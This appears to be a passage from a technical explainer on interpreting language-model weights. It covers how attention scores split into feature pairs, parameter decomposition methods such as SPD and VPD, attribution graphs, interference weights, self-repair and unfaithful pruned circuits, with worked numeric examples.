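contribution of a pair = activation of the first feature × strength of the pair × activation of the second

The strength comes from W_Q and W_K. Suppose a feature for "is" and similar verbs has an activation of 2, a feature for "it" has an activation of 1.5, and the pair has a strength of 0.8. The pair adds 2.4 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight on "it" by about 11 relative to the weights on other tokens.

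Kamath and colleagues (2025) used this kind of split to add attention to attribution graphs, diagrams of how strongly the features in a network influence each other on a particular text. Their features come from cross-layer transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce what a model's feed-forward layers compute while using only a few features at a time. Unlike attention weights, the method directly explains why a score is high. But its account of the parameters is limited by the features, because anything they leave out of x and z is also missing from the pairs.

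In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) raise a different objection, that the approach does not divide attention layers into working parts that can span several heads.

### Why one head is often the wrong unit

Suppose three heads each put 30% of their attention on the previous token, and a later layer adds up their outputs. Removing one head leaves two thirds of the signal from that token. Someone who studied the heads separately would find three weak effects, each mixed with whatever else that head does.

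Braun and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a small language model, where several heads share a computation and one of them also takes part in others. In the second of the model's four layers, this head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and consider it responsible for the behaviour, but most of the other heads in the layer are at least weakly involved too. The previous-token head also attends to punctuation further back.

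Parameter decomposition, the method Braun and colleagues used, aims to split a network's weights into pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. It doesn't assume that heads or units are the right parts. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights used to look up this fact could form one piece even if they belong to many neurons.

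### How to split a weight matrix

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), used pieces that were each as large as the whole network. It used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered for an input, ran the network with only the top few, and trained the pieces to reproduce the original output. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a hundred APD pieces take as much memory as a hundred networks, someone has to choose in advance how many pieces an input will need, and the method inherits the errors of gradient-based scores.

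Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into subcomponents. A subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, which means that it measures a single pattern in the incoming signal and writes the result in a single direction:

subcomponent = U Vᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the pattern V and writes in the direction U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

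A matrix can be split in many ways. The table shows two splits of the first-layer weights of the small network from the earlier sections, in which h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) and the output is 2h1 − h2.

| Split | One subcomponent | The other subcomponent |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | Weights into h1: 1 and 1 | Weights into h2: 2 and −3 |
| By input | Weights from x1: 1 and 2 | Weights from x2: 1 and −3 |

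SPD chooses between them based on how many subcomponents the network needs on its training data. Suppose this data consists only of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). On (1, 0), h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2, so the output is 0. Removing either unit's weights changes the output, so the split by unit needs both subcomponents. The split by input needs neither, because the weights from x2 have no effect and the contributions from x1's weights cancel however much those weights are scaled together. On (0, 1), each split needs one subcomponent. The split by input is therefore the better description of what the network does on this data.

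The example also shows why a single removal test isn't enough. On (1, 0), removing both units' weights at once leaves the output at 0, so a test that removes everything supposedly unnecessary together would wrongly indicate that neither unit matters. SPD instead requires the output to stay the same however much of each unnecessary subcomponent remains.

To find out which subcomponents are necessary, SPD trains small auxiliary networks to predict a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. It then runs the original network with every subcomponent at a random strength:

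strength = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0.2 can have any strength from 0.2 to 1, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training lowers the importances while keeping the output close to the original, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if the network needs it on that input.

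SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025) then extended it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model and found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small. According to Braun and colleagues, that work covered only one layer of GPT-2 small and didn't test the worst combinations of ablations.

### Searching for the worst ablation

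Testing with random strengths can miss a bad decomposition. Suppose the auxiliary networks wrongly give both units' weights an importance of 0 on the input (1, 0). Removing both units' weights causes no error, and setting them to random strengths causes an average error of about 0.67. But keeping one unit's weights at full strength and removing the other's causes an error of 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the paper by Braun and colleagues, therefore adds a search for such cases. Its method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find strengths that change the model's output as much as possible, then trains the subcomponents and importances to keep the output stable at those strengths. The search can weaken each subcomponent only as far as its importance allows.

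VPD trains on a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search chooses the strengths | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the strengths are random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
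| Delta | Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

These weights don't rank the losses, because the losses have very different scales. By the end of training, the delta loss was 0.0000024 and the importance loss was 1,102.

The frequency loss deals with a weakness of SPD, which could combine two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. If f is the number of tokens in a batch that need a subcomponent, the loss grows roughly with f × log2(1 + f). A subcomponent that 4 tokens need contributes 4 × log2(5), or about 9.3. If it is split into two subcomponents, each needed by 2 tokens, they contribute 2 × 2 × log2(3), or about 6.3 in total. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so without the frequency loss, training would not favor the split.

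VPD also has a better way to predict a subcomponent's importance. SPD based its prediction only on how strongly that subcomponent responded to the input. VPD uses one large auxiliary transformer that receives activations from every layer, so it can take into account what happens elsewhere in the model.

### The decomposition of a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. They split its 24 weight matrices into subcomponents and left the embeddings whole. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

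The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
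| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned late in training. The subcomponents that VPD identifies as necessary therefore reproduce the model's basic abilities better than its finer ones.

The gap is larger in adversarial tests. The researchers measured the difference between the original and altered predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal.

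Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but they don't think it should be complete. A model in superposition contains many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise. The noise normally cancels out, but a search could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative. To prevent this, their evaluation makes the search use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

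### Subcomponents compared with transcoders

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model. Transcoders with standard training increased the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained both methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it did better on tests that differed from its training.

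To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD scored about as well as transcoders with standard training and better than those trained on the final output, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1. Discarding them hardly affected the model's predictions.

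This test shows that the texts have something in common, but not that the labels describe it correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the eight-word labels after reading up to 30 examples per subcomponent, along with statistics about the tokens involved. Some labels were wrong. For instance, two subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this.

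VPD has a clearer advantage over transcoders when given extra capacity. Transcoders with more features tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. When VPD's capacity varied from half to four times the original amount, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted with a stricter threshold than the figure of 10,000). An important subcomponent is therefore less likely to be an arbitrary fragment of a larger one.

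### Attention behaviours in the query and key weights

In an attention layer, the score splits into pairs of subcomponents much as it splits into pairs of features:

contribution of a pair = reading of the query subcomponent × overlap of the pair × reading of the key subcomponent

The overlap depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If the angle grows by 60 degrees per token, an overlap of 1 falls to 0.5 at a distance of one token and to −0.5 at two. So the same pair can raise attention to nearby tokens and lower it to distant ones.

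One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer work this way. The model needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, and their overlap is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that the pair produces the previous-token behaviour across heads. It also partly answers the worry that VPD would miss mechanisms that are nearly always active because it favours subcomponents needed on few tokens.

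The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The model needs this key subcomponent on 16% of tokens. The pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and different heads cover different distances. The evidence here comes from the pair's share of the attention scores, not from an experiment that removed the pair.

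In a third case, importance can correct a reading based on activations. One query subcomponent responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is", and rarely after "she" or "they". This is because a query subcomponent affects attention only if a matching key is present. The researchers found two such keys, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Value subcomponents that respond to pronouns and similar words are often important at the same tokens, which suggests that the layer carries information about these words to the verb. The detector is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

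### Tracing a prediction through the whole model

To follow a prediction from the input tokens to the output, Braun and colleagues built attribution graphs of subcomponents. The strength of each connection is:

attribution = importance of the source × activation of the source × gradient of the target with respect to the source

They block the gradient from passing through other subcomponents, so each connection represents only a direct effect. This is the activation-times-gradient method from earlier sections, applied to pieces of weights.

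In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Two paths contribute most to this prediction. The first carries information about female gender from "princess" to the next position, through the attention layer in the last quarter of the model. The second starts at "lost" and raises the probability of words such as "her" that can follow a verb. Removing one subcomponent of the first path, in the last attention layer's output matrix, changed the top prediction to "his".

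The researchers made two versions of this graph. For the larger one, they kept the subcomponents needed to withstand random and adversarial ablation. For the smaller one, they only required the model to give "her" a high probability with everything else switched off.

| Graph | Other subcomponents off | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
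| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form the two paths almost exactly, but the small graph leaves out computations that favour other words. As a result, it predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does. The adversarial test shows how much those missing computations matter. Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same fault, since it relied on masks without such a test.

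For "The prince lost his crown", the larger graph has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence appear in it at the same positions. The part of the path that carried female gender is missing. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the prince sentence's small graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default and needs specific weights to override it.

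In a second example, the model predicts a closing ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the output subcomponents of the third attention layer at "v", that probability fell to 0.02, while the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The layer therefore carries information about which kind of bracket is open, though the rest of the model still predicts that some bracket will close.

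Even the larger versions of these graphs have gaps, because the researchers traced only the main paths, and 150 subcomponents are too many to read easily. Gradients can also underestimate attention's effect. If the first token's score in the two-token example were 10, its attention weight would be 0.99995. Changing the score slightly would then barely affect the output, but setting it to zero would raise the output from 0.2 to 1.1.

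### Changing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent's description is right, editing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Goodfire calls this kind of editing "brain surgery". Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They left the pattern it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the model predict "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, without further training.

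The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the edit did. Hand editing may therefore be useful when examples are scarce, but it isn't yet the more precise method. Braun and colleagues also say they picked a favourable case, because the model has several subcomponents that deal almost only with emoticons.

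### How close the methods come to a single account

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to follow. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) further trains an existing transformer with a penalty on attention connections, while keeping its loss close to the original. Each token then attends to far fewer others, so there are fewer paths to trace. This narrows down where information came from, but it doesn't identify the weights responsible. Any explanation is also of the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

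| Approach | Parameters | Features | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores split into feature pairs | Through the strength of each pair | Yes, from transcoders | Yes, through attribution graphs |
| Sparse attention post-training | No | Only with another method | Fewer connections between tokens |
| VPD | Yes, as subcomponents | Labels for what each subcomponent responds to | Yes, through attribution graphs |

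VPD comes closest to what Payne and colleagues proposed. It finds which pieces of the weights a prediction depends on, describes what they respond to and connects them to particular tokens, all within the original model. Comparing the prince and princess sentences is a basic version of the masking test in the combined procedure, since changing one word removed the path that began at that word. Splitting scores into feature pairs works better when someone already has good features and wants to know why a head attended to a token.

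However, VPD doesn't explain single weights. A subcomponent of a query matrix in this model has 768 × 768 entries, and each entry of the original matrix is the sum of every subcomponent's contribution to it. Someone starting from a high-ranking weight would first have to find which subcomponents account for its value, and these might be several unrelated ones.

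## When does an important weight have no meaning of its own?

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units, but the weights attached to a shared unit then serve several features. A description of any one feature covers only part of what those weights do.

### One weight for two features

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a minimal case. A network has to double two features, a and b, but has only one unit to carry both. The unit has no ReLU, so it can store a as a positive activation and b as a negative one, which makes its activation h = a − b. A single weight of 2 doubles h, and the network reads a from the positive part of the result and b from the negative part.

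| a | b | h | Doubled signal | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first two rows are correct. In the third, the outputs should be 6 and 2, but this error matters little if the two features rarely occur together. Setting the weight to zero destroys both outputs, so the weight would rank high for inputs that contain a and for inputs that contain b. Someone who looked only at inputs that contain a would correctly conclude that the weight doubles a, but would miss its effect on b.

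Olah and colleagues accept that it is tempting to say the weight means "doubles whatever the unit carries", because the two features share it perfectly. This interpretation is less natural when the features are not exact opposites, since each then needs a somewhat different value from the weight. They also point out a problem for methods that split a weight into parts that sum to it. If each feature had its own doubling weight, the two would add up to 4, but the network needs only 2. In such cases the shared weight is more like the maximum of what the features need than the sum.

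### Connections that nobody needs

Superposition also links unrelated features. Suppose five features have to pass through two units and come out unchanged. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane spanned by the two units, with 72 degrees between neighbours. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the signal points in that feature's direction. The effective connection between two features is therefore the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 from a feature to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two.

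If only the first feature is present, with an activation of 1, its neighbours each receive 0.31 even though they are absent. A bias of −0.31 would bring them to zero but would also reduce the first feature to 0.69. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They are by-products of superposition that do not help the network and often make it slightly worse. In this example, ten actual weights produce 25 effective connections between features, known as virtual weights, and 20 of those are interference.

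A weight's size alone does not show whether it is a wanted connection or interference. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two overlapped in size. Training a second copy from a different random start can help tell them apart, because wanted connections tend to reappear and interference tends not to. Olah and colleagues describe all this as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

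Transformer Circuits Thread has since published an example from a trained one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

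Ranking weights by importance instead of size largely solves this problem. Importance is measured here by effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's predictions. The weight to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN", and the weight to "E" rose to second place. The most effective weights overwhelmingly lowered the loss, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any weight that raised it. Lower in the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

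This is encouraging for the 2024 proposal, which starts from importance. But the filter leaves far too many weights to read. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, but left around 100 million. Even 2% of the virtual weights would be about twice the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a different set of features would help more than a better score.

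### Parts that matter only together

Ranking by importance fails when units can substitute for each other. Suppose a network outputs min(1, h1 + h2), and h1 and h2 both equal 1, so the output is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradients are also zero, because the sum of 2 is above the limit of 1. Ranking by single-unit removal or by gradient therefore puts these units last, although they alone produce the output. A Shapley value would give each unit 1/2, because it averages over the orders in which the units can be added, and whichever is added first contributes the whole output.

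Language models contain something similar, though less tidy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. They measured how much each layer adds directly to the score of the predicted token, and how much that score falls when the layer's output is swapped for its output on another prompt. The swap should lower the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, because it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less.

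Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ranking heads by ablation would count less than half of this head's direct contribution. They found self-repair in many late heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

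Some self-repair happens without another component taking over. The models rescale their combined signal to a standard size before making a prediction. Removing a head usually shrinks the signal, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. If the correct token has a score of 10 and removing the head takes away 0.5, a 2% amplification raises the remaining 9.5 to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head, and they doubt that a single mechanism explains the rest.

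Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only removing the core's signal, they set it to a range of strengths. A strength λ of 1 leaves the core alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the core its value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later part of the model was close to a straight line:

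contribution = own + γ × λ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the counterweight contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. With the core's signal removed, it contributes 1. If the core itself was worth 5, the model loses only 2, because the counterweight's contribution rises by 3. It rises because removing the core's signal also removes the −3 that depended on it, not because anything switched on in response to the damage.

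Of the 81 later parts they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others reasonably well. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude where a part's input weights lined up with the core's output weights, which suggests that reading the weights could help find a group's members. The evidence covers one task at one token position, plus seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small, so it does not yet explain the noise on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their setting, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for theirs.

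Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature in the tiny transformer responds to line breaks, and its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. The attention layer sends the feature almost exactly the opposite signal about position, so the two add up to something close to a constant. Describing either set of weights alone would be misleading. For example, the positive weights alone would make the feature look like a position detector. The remedy for both redundancy and cancellation is to remove parts together as well as one at a time, and to describe their combined effect.

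### Readable does not mean important

A clear description of a part is weak evidence of how much the part matters. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which parts to test, looking for parts that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Outside the core, many of these parts had no measurable influence on the answer, and others opposed it.

Early work also found that class-selective units matter no more than others to an image classifier's overall accuracy. By contrast, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, in sparse language models, descriptions held up most often for weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001. About a quarter of these weights passed the robust test, a larger share than among all sampled weights.

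The two results measure different things. A unit's selectivity depends on when it activates, and a unit can be active only for dogs even if later layers ignore it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's programs must predict where removing a weight changes the output, so their test builds in some link between importance and readability. Even so, about three quarters of the high-impact weights failed the test.

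Some important parts of a network may have a role that isn't worth describing. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) ranked the units of sparse models by how much removing them harmed performance on a task. Many of the top units were active on most tokens and followed no pattern he could recognise. He suspects that they keep signals in their usual range, much as a constant bias would. If he is right, "keeps the signal at its normal level" may be a complete description of them, even though it doesn't identify anything the model attends to.

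### A readable circuit can be the wrong one

Many of those top units were also missing from the circuits that pruning had found for the same tasks. Drori's main argument is that such circuits can be small, readable and accurate without showing how the model works. He trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and used the approach of Gao and colleagues, which searches for the fewest units that can do a task alone. Sparse models mostly gave smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported. He then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from:

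- **A nonsense task.** He asked for circuits that predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10.
- **Attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when choosing the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the circuit kept only value signals that are nearly zero everywhere except at names.
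- **Changed roles.** One unit has positive activations on male names in the full model and negative activations on female names in the circuit.
- **New cases.** He pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always differ in gender. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

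An invented example shows how pruning can produce such results. A model computes p − q + u from three signals and predicts "she" if the result is high.

| Name | p | q | u | Whole model | p alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Male | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the whole model, p and q cancel, so u determines the output. But p alone also separates the names, so a search for the smallest accurate circuit could keep p and discard u. The resulting explanation of the model would be wrong, even though p does detect female names and is essential to the circuit.

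One commenter on the post, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same thing and suggested letting an adversary restore any of the discarded parts. Restoring q gives a total of 0 for both names, which exposes the false circuit. A circuit that keeps only u would also fail, because restoring q without p spoils its answers. A circuit must therefore keep all three signals to pass the test, which makes faithful circuits larger.

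Drori applies his conclusion only to the pruning method, not to sparse training. His version of the method sets discarded units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replace them with their average activations. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though choosing a pronoun might then have taken around 100 units. Another commenter reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp".

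Gao and colleagues partly answer this. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, and their prediction about long nested lists held in the full model. Both tests involve the parts that pruning discards. They are evidence for the circuits the researchers checked by hand, but not for every circuit the search returns. Even in the circuit for quotation marks, only some of the units kept exactly one meaning across the whole training distribution.

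Other methods have related problems. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because nobody prunes them directly for accuracy, but asks for tests of this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same answers. This criticism applies less to descriptions of single weights, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim change one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model in place.

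### Descriptions that fit only their own data

Luck is a simpler reason those descriptions can fail. The method writes 100 programs for a weight and keeps the best. If all 100 were worthless but each had an independent 1% chance of passing on a particular sample of text, at least one would pass 63% of the time. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the programs for Pythia-70m on the text used to write them, 12.0% of the weights passed, more than twice the share that passed on new text. In the sparse Python model, 37.3% passed on the original text, only two percentage points more than on new text.

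Checking a weight's description on new text makes a lucky match less likely, but it doesn't show whether the description holds for other kinds of text, because all the samples for a model came from the same kind. The sparse Python model has a loss of 2.34 on Python code, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, so it predicts text much less well outside code. Nobody has tested whether "matters at two-digit numbers" still holds for a weight when the numbers appear in French prose. A description can fail badly when new cases differ in a way that the old ones never did, as happened with the circuits that failed on two people of the same gender.

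Interference can create a strong virtual weight between two features that never occur together in the training text. The weight has no effect until an unusual input contains both features. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. A ranking based on ordinary text would place these weights near the bottom. The best precaution is to state the kind of input for which a description should hold, and to test the description on inputs chosen to differ from that kind.

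### Which unit should one interpret?

Many of these failures come from describing a piece that is too small, too large or cut in the wrong place. The table compares the main choices.

| What to describe | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | It exists in the network, and one can edit it directly | In dense models it rarely has a describable role |
| Unit or filter | People can look at what activates it | It may respond to several unrelated features |
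| Subcomponent | It can cut across units and attention heads | It depends on how someone trained the decomposition |
| Virtual weight between features | Both ends may have readable labels | There are very many, and some are interference |
| Circuit | It shows what parts do together | It usually covers one task and may be unfaithful |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim favour single weights in sparse models because using them avoids the question of whether a learned decomposition reflects the model or the decomposition's own training objective. The case for units is also stronger than it once seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders find. If this holds widely, describing the two neurons that an important weight connects would often be enough.

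The subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues don't depend on the boundaries between neurons or heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. The doubling example suggests that this assumption can fail. Virtual weights also have a practical drawback. Each is a product of several matrices, so removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

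A few removal tests could help someone who starts from a ranked weight decide what to describe. If removing the weight and removing its whole filter change the same predictions, the filter is probably the right thing to describe. If they change different predictions, either the weight needs its own description or the filter has several roles that need to be described separately. If the weight matters only when some other part is missing, describing either one alone will lead to wrong predictions, so one description should cover both.
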